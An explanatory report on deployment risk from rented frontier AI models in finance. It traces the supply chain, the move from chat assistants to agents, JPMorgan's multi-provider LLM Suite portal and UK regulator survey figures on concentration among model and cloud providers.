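# Frontier AI models as infrastructure in finance and aviation, and how this changes deployment risk

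## How a rented AI model becomes part of a firm's infrastructure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise a contract, write computer code and answer a customer's question, whereas older business AI usually did one job, such as flagging suspicious card payments. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research to which more than 100 experts contributed. Most banks and airlines therefore rent. For a financial firm, the choice is often between someone else's model and no generative AI at all, as the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of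 Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) put it. (The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities.)

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, firms that rented a model typically began by giving staff a chat window. Banks, insurers and airlines are now also connecting models to software development, customer service and daily operations. Employees carry on without a chat window during an outage, but if a model that sorts incoming claims goes down, the claims pile up. Because many firms rent from the same few suppliers, this may happen at many firms at once. Deployment risk, the likelihood and size of harm from using a model in a particular process, includes the harm from losing the model.

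### The path of one request

Suppose a bank customer does not recognise an £80 card payment and types a complaint into the bank's app. The app adds instructions to her message (be polite, do not promise a refund) and perhaps some details of the payment. If the bank bought this software from a vendor instead of writing it itself, the message also passes through the vendor's systems.

From there the text goes to the model provider, the company that develops the model and sells access to it. It travels through an application programming interface (API), which lets the bank's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The provider may filter out harmful requests or answers. The model runs in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, on specialised chips from a company such as Nvidia. The answer returns by the same route.

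The Financial Stability Board counts five layers in this supply chain: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and user-facing applications. The training data is used before the model goes on sale, so a customer's request never touches it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, also includes the electricity that runs the data centres and the minerals on which electricity supply depends. A bank usually has contracts only with its nearest suppliers, but it may still depend on a chip maker through its cloud provider.

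*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced these relationships through more than 13,000 public documents and concluded that they form a network more than a chain. One company often occupies several layers, and access to a model can be indirect. The paper's data show ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft cloud licence. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked as the most central companies, but that ranking calls for some caution because the search began from a list of 36 model providers that included all five. Whatever the exact order, the difficulty for a bank is that its dispute software and its staff assistant may come from different vendors but run on the same provider's model.

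### Four stages of use

How heavily the bank relies on this arrangement depends on the work it gives the model. At the simplest stage, an employee in the disputes team keeps a chat assistant open beside her usual screens and asks it to draft a letter to the cardholder, which she corrects and sends. If the model stops working, she writes the letter herself. She is also the one who can catch mistakes in the draft, although people tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias.

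The bank can then connect the model to its own documents. Software searches the dispute policy, the card network's rules and the case file, and adds the relevant passages to the request. Losing the model now causes a longer delay, because someone has to find the right clause by hand. Errors are also harder to see. An answer that cites paragraph 14 of the policy looks as though somebody has checked it, and the employee won't discover that paragraph 14 is about something else unless she opens it. In 2025, the credit-rating and data company S&P Global reviewed banks' use of AI and found that few had connected client and transaction data to their customer chatbots, largely because of privacy concerns.

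A model built into a workflow runs automatically. In a bank's dispute process, for example, each new payment dispute goes to the model first, and an employee then sees the case with the model's analysis attached. Visa and the software company ServiceNow have designed a service of this kind for banks. The AI analyses current and historical data, such as how many disputes the customer has filed before, and leaves the resolution to a human agent, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*. Merchants can also buy tools to contest disputes, such as Chargeback Agent, which collects the merchant's evidence and drafts a reply that the merchant can approve with one click (Digital Transactions, 2026).

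If the model stops working at this stage, disputes keep arriving unsorted, and the bank needs people that day who can sort them. A mistake may attract less attention than an outage. If the model ranks a real fraud as a minor case, the dispute may sit at the bottom of the queue until the cardholder complains or an auditor happens to sample it.

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. In one banking case from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test for customer-support agents, the agent has to record that it has verified the customer, look up past disputes, check for pending replacement cards, find the customer's accounts and pay a $75 card balance from a checking account. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) presents a case study of an agent for "Where is my card?" enquiries, with a tool that can order a replacement card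 to the same address or a new one.

For the £80 payment, an agent might block the card, order another and credit the money. If the model fails halfway through, the customer could be left with a blocked card and no replacement, and an employee would have to work out which steps it had completed. If the agent issues a wrong refund, the money will already have moved by the time anyone checks, and the customer may notice before the bank does. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure causes harm.

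A firm can move from a workflow to an agent without buying anything new. Customers of Chargeback Agent, for example, choose how much autonomy to give it, so the same product can prepare replies for approval or handle more of the process itself.

Most banks had not gone that far by late 2025. S&P Global analysed three years of earnings calls and other presentations from about 550 banks and found that 43% reported using AI internally by the third quarter of 2025, while 9% reported using it in customer-facing systems. These figures cover all types of AI, but only the uses that banks chose to discuss. Most banks with chatbots still passed complex questions to staff. The Financial Stability Board also said in October 2025 that the use of generative AI in critical functions appeared limited so far.

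### When a model counts as infrastructure

A model becomes infrastructure when other processes depend on it, work stops or gets markedly worse without it, and replacing it takes planning. Wide use alone is not enough. If a bank gave every employee a chat assistant and then lost it for a day, the only effect might be that some letters took longer to write.

The dispute-sorting model plausibly meets all three. The staff who decide cases wait for its output, the queue backs up without it, and a substitute needs testing before the bank can rely on it. The letter-writing assistant probably meets none of them. The document tool may or may not qualify, depending on whether the bank still has a usable way to search its policies without it.

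These tests draw on the questions that the Financial Stability Board recommends asking about outside suppliers, including how critical a service is and how much money and time switching would take. The Board defines a critical service more narrowly, as one whose failure could seriously impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Much of what counts as infrastructure will not meet that definition. The Board also advises firms to reassess criticality periodically, because reliance on a service changes over time. For example, if a team stops training new staff to sort disputes by hand, the model becomes harder to do without, even if nobody recorded a decision to rely on it more.

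Firms may underestimate how hard it is to replace a model, since another provider's model is available through an API. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that a firm name a fallback for each model it uses. The fallback is the next-best model from a different provider on the capability that the task requires. The firm measures the performance gap between the two models in Elo points, a rating scale that originated in chess, and decides in advance how large a gap it can accept, such as 2 points or 10. The paper says that any fallback also needs separate operational, security, legal and risk reviews, which a bank would want to finish before an outage.

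### How a rented model differs from ordinary software

Rented AI models fit badly into the routines that banks and airlines have for outside software, which they have relied on for decades. Under these routines, a firm tests a new version, approves it, installs it and keeps a way to go back to the previous one.

One difficulty is that the output varies. A program that calculates interest should give the same figure for the same balance every time, but Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems can produce inconsistent outputs even from identical inputs. A test therefore yields an estimate of how often the model goes wrong, and that estimate can be imprecise. If a bank runs 100 test disputes, a fair sample of its real ones, and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). On 100,000 disputes a year, that would be about 3,000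 mistakes. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances for AI.

The supplier can also change the product. Software on a bank's own servers generally stays the same until somebody installs an update, whereas a rented model runs on machines the bank does not control. Developers continue to adjust their systems after release, so the bank's application can start behaving differently even though nobody at the bank has changed it. Developers also set the price and the rules on acceptable use, and decide when to retire a model.

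Finally, the customer cannot inspect the model, partly because the provider keeps it secret. Banks are used to such secrecy, since they often cannot read the source code of packaged software, but the engineers who wrote that software can usually trace a wrong result to its cause. With a frontier model, even researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. If a bank asks its provider why the model rejected a customer's dispute, the provider may have no reliable explanation to give.

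Firms can avoid some of these problems by using an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes infrastructure that an organisation controls from external services, which take less work to operate but make the organisation dependent on a supplier. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides when to update it, and no provider can switch it off, but the bank has to do the work of running it. The model's output still varies, and the explanations are no better than with a rented model.

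### The five parts of deployment risk

The risk of putting a rented model into a process has several parts. Availability is the risk that the firm can't reach the model when it needs it, because of an outage, a usage limit or a sudden change in the provider's policy. Change is the risk that the model starts to answer differently, or that the provider retires it and the firm has to move to another. Error is the risk that a wrong output reaches a decision, and the damage depends heavily on how many cases go through before someone notices. Authority concerns what the model may do without a person's approval. If the model misjudges the £80 payment, the result is a bad draft when it is working in a chat window, but a bad refund when it is working as an agent that can issue one.

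Concentration risk arises when many processes or firms depend on the same few suppliers. Bengio and colleagues write that widespread reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure", because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, in finance, healthcare and education. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, distinguishes concentration from correlation, in which independent deployments suffer losses together because of a shared outside trigger, such as a court ruling that expands liability. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses and make the same mistakes. A bank with a second provider is therefore protected if it loses the first, but much less so if both models misjudge the same disputes.

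The insurance paper says that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, so a single failure would not take down every application at once. That is reasonable if the other provider is working and can handle the extra demand. However, dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reported a morning when three providers had trouble at once. Demand on the backup is also hard to predict. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience, individually reasonable choices of supplier can add up to a collective vulnerability that no single firm can fully observe. A bank may choose its fallback model carefully and still have no way of knowing how many other banks would switch to the same one within the same hour.

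## JPMorgan's LLM Suite: one bank's route from chat assistant to agents

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, rents models from more than one provider and gives its staff access to them through its own portal, LLM Suite. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT.) The portal opened in summer 2024 as a chat assistant. By early 2026, employees were also connecting it to the bank's applications and daily workflows. The case shows how a bank can come to rely on rented models, and how far having more than one provider protects it.

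### Who has access and who uses it

The first version of LLM Suite was a general-purpose assistant. In a July 2024 internal memo, JPMorgan told asset and wealth management staff to think of it as a research analyst, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan staff now have an AI research analyst* (2024). It could help with writing, spreadsheet problems and document summaries, but it had no specialist knowledge of the division's work. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that about 50,000 employees had access at that point.

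The bank made the tool optional and rolled it out in phases. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) reports that it had 200,000 "onboarded users" within eight months. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, later cited about 230,000 users in American Banker's interview *Innovation of the Year* and nearly 250,000 people with access in McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture*.

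The most informative figure on actual use comes from Waldron, who said in the McKinsey interview that a little under half of employees use generative AI tools every day. It is not entirely clear whether he meant half of all employees or half of those with access. *Future-Ready by Design*, a letter from JPMorganChase's chief operating officer, puts the bank's workforce at more than 320,000, so half of all employees would be about 160,000 people. Half of those with access would be about 125,000, and CeFPro Connect, relaying a CNBC report, describes the figure that way. VentureBeat put the share of employees who use the suite at more than 60% but did not say how often they use it.

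Lawyers use LLM Suite to compare and draft contracts, credit staff use it to extract terms from loan documents, and bankers use it to prepare for client meetings.

### How the portal works

Suppose a credit analyst wants to compare the covenants (the conditions a borrower has promised to meet) in two loan agreements. She signs in to LLM Suite and asks there. Waldron advises that once a bank has decided how to bring models into the firm, it should block every other route, so that nobody pastes a client's contract into a consumer chatbot.

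Her question first reaches software that the bank controls, which American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* calls an abstraction layer. This layer gives different models a common interface, so the bank can add or remove a model without rebuilding the portal. The launch version used OpenAI's technology, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war*, and CeFPro Connect also lists Anthropic as a supplier. The bank tests each new model for safety, security and suitability before adding it. Employees have some choice of model, since one may be better at coding and another at long documents.

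The platform can also search the bank's own data and add what it finds to the request. For the analyst, the search might add the borrower's latest accounts. VentureBeat reported that the platform connects to documents and to customer, personnel, trading, finance and risk systems. Before connecting a source, the bank asks who is responsible for it and whether it duplicates or contradicts another one.

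The request and the added material then go to the model. Waldron told American Banker that banks can access models through the developer's business service, a cloud provider, a software vendor or an open-source release, and that each route carries different risks. He did not say how JPMorgan divides its traffic among them. He said the bank does not allow third parties to train models on its data. American Banker also wrote that the models "are trained on" the bank's proprietary data, which seems to conflict with that rule unless the phrase refers to the search step or to small models the bank adapts itself.

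Permissions matter more as a portal connects to more data. If it can search personnel records, it has to check what each employee may see, or a question about pay could bring up a colleague's salary. The portal is also a natural place to log who asked what, which documents the search added and which model answered. If a model misread covenants, the bank could use the logs to find the affected credit files. Waldron said JPMorgan built the platform in-house partly to understand data lineage, or where its data comes from and where it goes. The bank has described its permissions and logs only in general terms.

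Building the portal also changed how the bank pays for AI. Vendors usually charge for commercial AI tools per user, so a manager has to justify every licence in advance. Waldron said the only variable cost of LLM Suite is computing, so an employee who never opens it adds nothing to the bill. The bank can also send simple work to cheaper models. In PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026), chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said that summarising an analyst's report, for example, does not need the most expensive model. He called spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that providers bill for, trivial for the first half of 2026 but forecast that it would accelerate meaningfully in the second half.

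### Which dependencies remain

JPMorgan planned from the start to avoid relying on one model provider. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has since given another reason to keep its options open. He wrote in his 2026 letter to shareholders that the bank could not yet predict the winners and losers in AI, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon*.

The portal does give the bank some protection. If one provider raised its prices or had an outage, JPMorgan could send requests to another without teaching 250,000 people to use a new tool. It would also keep its data connections, which belong to the bank's platform. A bank that had bought a finished assistant from a model provider might have to rebuild those connections when it switched.

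Other dependencies are harder to remove. Models from two developers may run in the same cloud provider's data centres, where one outage could disable both. JPMorgan's exposure to this risk is difficult to judge from outside. Blake (2026) reported in *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* that the bank runs agents based on Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, in isolated environments with permissions limited to the task. That report is unconfirmed and concerns software engineers, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the platform.

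Prompts, the written instructions that accompany a request, also tie the bank to particular models. Employees have built their own assistants by giving a model a role and a set of instructions. State of AI (2025), in third-party notes on a podcast with Waldron, puts the number of assistants at about 30,000, but the figure is uncertain. Employees presumably adjusted many of those instructions until one model gave good answers. The abstraction layer can send the same instructions to a different model, but that model may interpret them differently, so checking thousands of assistants is a large part of the work of switching.

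Replacing the model behind an agent can cause a similar problem with tools. A model that looks up a customer record has to choose the right tool and supply the right details, and its replacement may do this less reliably even if it writes equally well. Staff also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. An analyst who has learned that the old model tends to miss footnotes will check them, but she may not know what the new one tends to miss.

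The portal is a new dependency. If its sign-in system or abstraction layer fails, employees lose access to every model behind it, no matter how many providers the bank has under contract.

### The alternative: building with one provider

Morgan Stanley took a more direct route, building two of its tools with OpenAI, a staff assistant and a product called Debrief, according to ABC Money's *Why Every Major Bank Is Secretly Building Its Own Large Language Model* (2026). The article is not a strong source and gives no results for either tool, so this section compares only the two banks' designs.

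A bank that uses one provider has less to build. Its engineers can write and test prompts for a single family of models, use features that competing models lack, and take problems to a supplier that knows the application. JPMorgan had to build a layer that works with several suppliers' models and test each model it added. Waldron's team began work in 2023, about a year before the launch. The bank's technology budget for 2026 is about $19.8 billion, and most banks could not spend on that scale.

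In return, JPMorgan should find it easier to negotiate prices and to move work off a model that performs poorly. The single-provider bank gives up much of this flexibility. If its supplier withdraws a model or changes the terms, it has to find and connect a substitute under time pressure. JPMorgan's advantage is smaller if its most important applications each run well on only one model, because each of those applications then depends on a single provider.

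### From assistants to agents

In its June 2025 announcement, JPMorgan named agents as the next step. Many of the assistants employees had built by then could probably only answer questions.

In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Barnum said in February that employees were moving beyond brainstorming and summaries and using the bank's internal APIs to build generative AI into applications and daily workflows. This is the step from chat window to workflow described in the previous section. That spring, the chief operating officer's letter announced an Employee Assistant, an agent that lets staff "get help and take action across the firm". The letter did not list the actions the agent may take without approval.

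The bank also reorganised around this work. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *AI remakes the org chart*, reported that JPMorgan was moving its AI research division into the business lines and planned to appoint data and analytics chiefs beside the heads of its main commercial and investment banking businesses. They described the goal as embedding AI platforms and agents in every decision made around the bank, which goes well beyond anything the bank had reported doing.

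In June 2026, Waldron announced plans for agents that could run "for an hour or two", compared with two or three minutes for existing agents, as Quartz (2026) reported from his interview with CNBC. The bank intended to deploy them later that year. In June, the technology was only "close to clearing" the security and governance hurdles, according to the CNBC reporter quoted in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026).

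Waldron had described two of the difficulties to McKinsey, one of which is access. When an employee asks an agent to do something and that agent calls a second agent or another system, someone has to decide whose credentials each of them uses. If the second agent has wider access than the employee, she may obtain data or trigger actions that the bank has not authorized her to. Waldron called this "a real problem" and said the industry needed better systems for managing identity and access.

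The other difficulty is checking the work. An employee can compare a short answer with its source, but an agent may take dozens of steps in an hour of analysis, each relying on earlier ones, and an error near the start can be hard to see in the final document. Kevin Buehler, a McKinsey partner who took part in the interview, added that reviewers may relax once a model is right 85% to 95% of the time. If an agent gets 95% of 1,000 files right, the reviewer still has to find the 50 bad ones, and may no longer expect errors after seeing so many correct files.

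### Does LLM Suite count as infrastructure?

VentureBeat wrote that JPMorgan treats AI as "a core infrastructure". By the three tests set out earlier (other processes depend on it, work stops or gets markedly worse without it, and replacing it takes planning), whether the platform counts as infrastructure depends on which part is being assessed.

The first test is the easiest to settle because employees have connected LLM Suite to applications and workflows, so some of the bank's processes now use it. The Employee Assistant adds more such processes.

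The second test is harder to apply because the bank has not published an account of what happens during an outage. Staff who only use the chat window would manage. A team that uses the platform to extract terms from hundreds of loan agreements might fall behind within a day if it no longer has people who can read them. The number of daily users doesn't measure how well people work without the tool.

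The individual models and the platform differ on the third test. JPMorgan designed the portal so that it could exchange models, although prompts and tools make this slower than the design suggests. Replacing the platform would take much more work. Waldron said his team adds another data set, application or connection every few weeks. A successor would need all of them, along with the permissions and the assistants that employees have built.

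LLM Suite is therefore probably infrastructure for some of the applications that call it, and a convenience for many of the people who chat with it. Its role as infrastructure is likely to grow as the bank connects more workflows to it. JPMorgan now relies less on any one model provider and more on its own platform.

### What the productivity figures measure

Most of the claims about results come from the bank, and they vary in quality. In May 2025, Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer, said people were gaining an average of one or two hours of productivity a week. Across 200,000 users, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 hours a week, equal to the working time of 5,000 to 10,000 full-time employees. American Banker, which reported the estimate, did not explain how the bank arrived at it. Waldron later told McKinsey that the bank does not try to measure hours saved precisely,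 so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

Even an accurate count of hours saved would not show that the bank had cut its costs or become faster. Waldron himself said that small savings within a long process often just shift the bottleneck. If a lawyer reviews a contract in one hour instead of three, but the approval committee meets only on Thursdays, the client still waits until Thursday. To shorten that wait, the bank would have to redesign the whole process.

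The bank is more systematic about its larger projects. It tracks the financial benefit of each AI initiative before work starts and again when the system goes into use. Waldron said that, by this measure, the benefit credited to AI, before costs, has grown by about 30% to 40% a year since the programme began. The total includes older forms of AI unrelated to LLM Suite, such as fraud detection. He gave no dollar amount, so the growth rate doesn't show how large the benefit is.

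JPMorgan also links a 20% rise in gross sales at its private bank to AI tools, InvestmentNews reported. Banks at least record sales anyway, but attributing the rise to AI requires a comparison, for example with advisers who did not yet have the tools, and InvestmentNews mentioned none. Rising markets or additional advisers could also increase sales, and the private bank was still hiring, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan’s private bank using AI to make advisers more efficient* (2026).

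Some of JPMorgan's most reliable figures are the least specific to AI. Barnum reported in February 2026 that the consumer bank's accounts per operations employee had risen 6% in a year. The bank can count both accounts and employees, but he presented the increase as an example of general productivity. He also said the bank had identified about $600 million in efficiencies, "some of which are AI-related", but did not say how much of the total that was.

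The benefits may be concentrated in a small share of the bank's AI projects. In July 2026, Dimon said the bank had around 1,000 AI use cases under development, of which about 50 were its largest efforts. LeMagIT (2026), a French technology publication, reported in September that the bank had deployed about 1,000 use cases and that only 5% had a "significant" impact. Since 5% of 1,000 is 50, the two reports may well rest on the same count, although they differ on whether the projects were already in use.

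Outside rankings do not resolve these questions. Evident, a firm that compares banks' use of AI, ranked JPMorgan first among 50 large banks in October 2026 using only public data, according to The Indian Express' *JPMorgan clinches top spot again* (2026). It also credited JPMorgan with the most reported outcomes from AI, a measure that favours banks that publish more of their results.

Other figures would be more useful for judging deployment risk: how often the models make mistakes in each workflow, how many of them staff catch, how long outages last, and how well a second model performs when the usual one is unavailable. JPMorgan's presentations and executive interviews include none of these. They also omit each provider's share of requests, so an outsider cannot tell whether the bank's second-largest supplier handles half the work or 2%.

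## What UK financial firms run, and who supplies it

Regulators can ask many firms how much they depend on each supplier, which gives a picture of the whole sector that one bank's disclosures cannot. The Bank of England (the UK's central bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published by the Bank of England on 26 October, reports the latest results.

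### Who took part

Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the survey was voluntary and that 196 firms responded. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Each of those 105 firms accounts for about one percentage point in the results.

Of the 196 respondents, 86% use AI, up from 75% of the 118 respondents in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Part of the rise may come from who answered. Firms with AI projects may be more willing to answer a survey about AI, and the mix of firms also affects the figure. Among respondents in 2024, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks used AI, compared with 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges. If twice as many insurers and international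 banks had answered that year, with the same rates of use, the overall figure would have been about 80%.

The questions also changed. The 2024 results count AI "use cases" and the 2026 results count "systems", and a firm might divide the same work differently under each. The figures below are therefore better evidence of the direction of a change than of its exact size.

| Measure | Share of what | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
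|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Responding firms | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI from third parties | Reported use cases or systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI from third parties | High-materiality use cases or systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud providers | Reported provider relationships | above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers | Reported provider relationships | 18% | 44% | 54% |

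### What the firms run

Generative AI makes up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, the closest category was foundation models (large models that firms can adapt to many tasks), at 17% of use cases. The most common type that year was gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many small decision trees into one prediction, at 32%. The 2024 and 2026 categories do not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

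A count of systems gives each one the same weight, whether it summarises meetings or checks every card payment for fraud, so the regulators also asked firms to rate each system's materiality. In the 2024 survey, this rating covered the number of customers affected, the system's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms rated about 7% of their systems as high-materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, but that the absolute number rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled.

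Many of the additions are probably generative tools for routine internal work. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems in 2026, up from 22%, and no other business area had more than 11%. In 2024, firms rated 71% of their foundation-model use cases as low-materiality.

The percentages of systems also reflect large firms more than small ones. Almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, and the ten firms with the most held 43% of all systems. The top ten respondents held 62% of the high-materiality systems, according to Lewis Silkin.

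Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80%, or about 84 firms, had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

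The 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, while the 2024 survey's 2% for fully autonomous decision-making was a share of use cases, so the two aren't directly comparable. A bank with 200 agents and a broker with one each count once in the 2026 figure, so it doesn't measure how many agents work without supervision.

### How much comes from outside

Third parties supply 39% of all reported systems and 53% of the high-materiality ones. Firms rate about 9% of third-party systems as high-materiality, compared with about 5% of the systems they class as their own. In 2024, by contrast, third-party use cases were no more likely to be high-materiality than use cases overall, at 16% for both.

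The survey summaries do not explain the change, but vendors may be selling more to departments where the stakes are high. Risk and compliance already bought 64% of its AI from third parties in 2024 and was one of the areas where high-materiality uses were most common.

Individual firms may also differ widely from the 53% figure. The top ten hold 62% of the high-materiality systems, so the third-party share of their systems could be anywhere from about 24% to 85%, depending on the share at the other firms. At 24%, the largest firms would build most of their important systems, while the other firms would buy theirs.

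The 39% figure probably understates how much firms depend on outside models. If generative AI makes up 56% of systems and third parties supply only 39%, at least 17% of all systems are generative AI that firms class as their own. Many of these systems presumably run on outside models. JPMorgan, for example, could reasonably class LLM Suite as internal because it built the portal itself.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about their internal ones. For internal systems, 77% reported deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For high-materiality third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A contract may give a bank advance notice of changes or compensation for a failure, but the bank still has to test for itself whether the model works on its own customers.

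This lack of knowledge makes routine checks harder. Banks test and monitor their models using the principles of model risk management, and just over half of respondents told the regulators they had difficulty applying these principles to vendors' models. The most common major constraint on buying AI from third parties was security and operational resilience, cited by 40% of respondents, followed by limited transparency at 34%. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of firms now, and 63% expect them to be within one to three years.

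### What the concentration figures count

The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest providers of model APIs account for 54%. These figures count relationships, which are only a crude measure of how much work each provider does.

In 2024, the regulators asked each firm to name its top three providers of cloud services, models and data, and then calculated each provider's share of all the names. These shares don't measure spending, volume of use or importance. Suppose a bank pays one model provider £20 million a year for an assistant and two others £50,000 each. If the bank names all three, each counts once, even though the first may answer a thousand times as many requests. And if one of the £50,000 contracts covers the model that screens payments for sanctions, losing it could do more damage than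 losing the assistant.

Asking for three names also limits the share any provider can appear to have. If every firm names three providers, one that serves all of them still gets only a third of the names. The 2026 figures may come from a different question, but if the format was similar, the largest provider could be doing a much larger share of the work than its share of relationships suggests.

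A bank can also get the same model through different companies, so one that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud might report a relationship with Anthropic, Amazon or both.

The combined share of 54% also does not show how the relationships are divided among the three providers. They might have 18% each, or one might have 40% and the others 10% and 4%. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, distinguishes these cases. It is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier with the whole market gives 10,000 and ten equal suppliers give 1,000.

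Three shares of 18% contribute 18² + 18² + 18² = 972 to the index. Shares of 40%, 10% and 4% contribute 1,600 + 100 + 16 = 1,716. If 23 smaller suppliers split the remaining 46% equally, at 2% each, they would add 92 in both cases, giving totals of 1,064 and 1,808. Dividing each total by 10,000 gives the chance that two relationships picked at random are with the same supplier, about 11% in the even case and 18% in the uneven one.

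For resilience, the largest provider's share matters at least as much as the index. The headline figure is 54% in both cases, but an outage at the largest provider would affect 18% of relationships in the even case and 40% in the uneven one.

The cloud figure is less ambiguous. Even if the three largest cloud providers had equal shares, they would contribute about 2,080 to the index, more than either example for models.

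### OpenAI's falling share at the largest banks

OpenAI's technology was behind a third of AI use cases at the world's 50 largest banks, down from half the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. The figure comes from Evident, which ranks banks on their use of AI. Anthropic and Google were gaining ground. Evident's chief executive, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, called the shift "natural diversification" and said many leading banks favour "model agnosticism", or building systems that can work with different providers' models, as JPMorgan has done.

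OpenAI may not have lost any work. If the banks went from 100 use cases to 180, a fall in OpenAI's share from half to a third would still mean a rise from 50 use cases to 60. Evident's ranking of banks uses only public data. If its figures on providers do too, they give more weight to banks that publicise their projects.

Evident's figure and the UK survey, in which the combined share of the three largest model providers rose from 44% to 54%, can both be right. Evident counts use cases at very large banks, while the survey counts relationships at UK firms of all sizes, but the two results could be consistent even within a single market. As an invented example, suppose the three largest providers had shares of 30%, 8% and 6% in 2024 and 20%, 18% and 16% in 2026. Their combined share would rise by ten points, but the leader would lose a third of its share, and the three providers' contribution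 to the Herfindahl index would fall slightly, from 1,000 to 980. This could happen if two challengers caught up with the leader while smaller suppliers lost ground. Losing the leader would then do less damage than before, but the failure of any of the three companies would matter, where previously only the leader's did.

### Whether three providers are safer than one

Spreading work across three providers reduces the average amount of work a firm loses to outages only if the firm can move work from one provider to another. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort claims, check invoices and answer customers, and each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. With one provider, all three processes stop together 1% of the time. If each process has a different provider, work can't be moved between them, and outages are independent, at least one process is down about 3% of the time, but all three almost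 never stop together. Failures are usually smaller but more frequent, and the average amount of lost work is the same.

If the three processes are steps in handling a single claim, the insurer is worse off, because each claim needs all three providers to be working. The whole process is then down about 3% of the time instead of 1%.

The main gain comes from a working fallback. If a second provider can take over claims sorting when the first is down, sorting stops only when both are down, which is about 0.01% of the time if their outages are independent. That figure is optimistic because providers sometimes have trouble on the same morning, but even a much less reliable fallback would prevent most of the lost time.

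A layer like JPMorgan's makes it easier to connect a fallback, but it doesn't make the fallback easier to trust. The Bank of England has looked at how firms build AI tools for cyber defence, and Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) reports that similar layers can also reduce early dependence on one model or vendor in those tools.

Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the survey described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but that "only a minority had tested exit plans". That minority could be 5% or 45%, and it is unclear whether it refers to firms or to relationships. The finding also appears to concern cloud providers, so testing of exit plans for model providers could be more or less common. Testing matters because a written plan might assume that the firm can copy its data to a new supplier over a weekend, and only a trial will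 reveal that it takes a month.

The benefit to the sector of using several providers depends on how the work is spread among them. If nine banks of equal size all use one provider, an outage stops the AI work at all nine. If three providers each serve three of the banks, an outage at one provider stops all the AI work at three banks, which is a third of the sector's total. If every bank instead divides its work equally among the three providers, an outage at one still stops a third of the sector's AI work, but it affects all nine banks.

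Which of the last two arrangements is worse depends on which service stops working. If nine banks each lose their meeting summaries for an afternoon, the financial system will cope. If all nine have chosen the same provider for payment screening because its model is the best at that task, payments could slow everywhere at once, and customers would have no unaffected bank to turn to.

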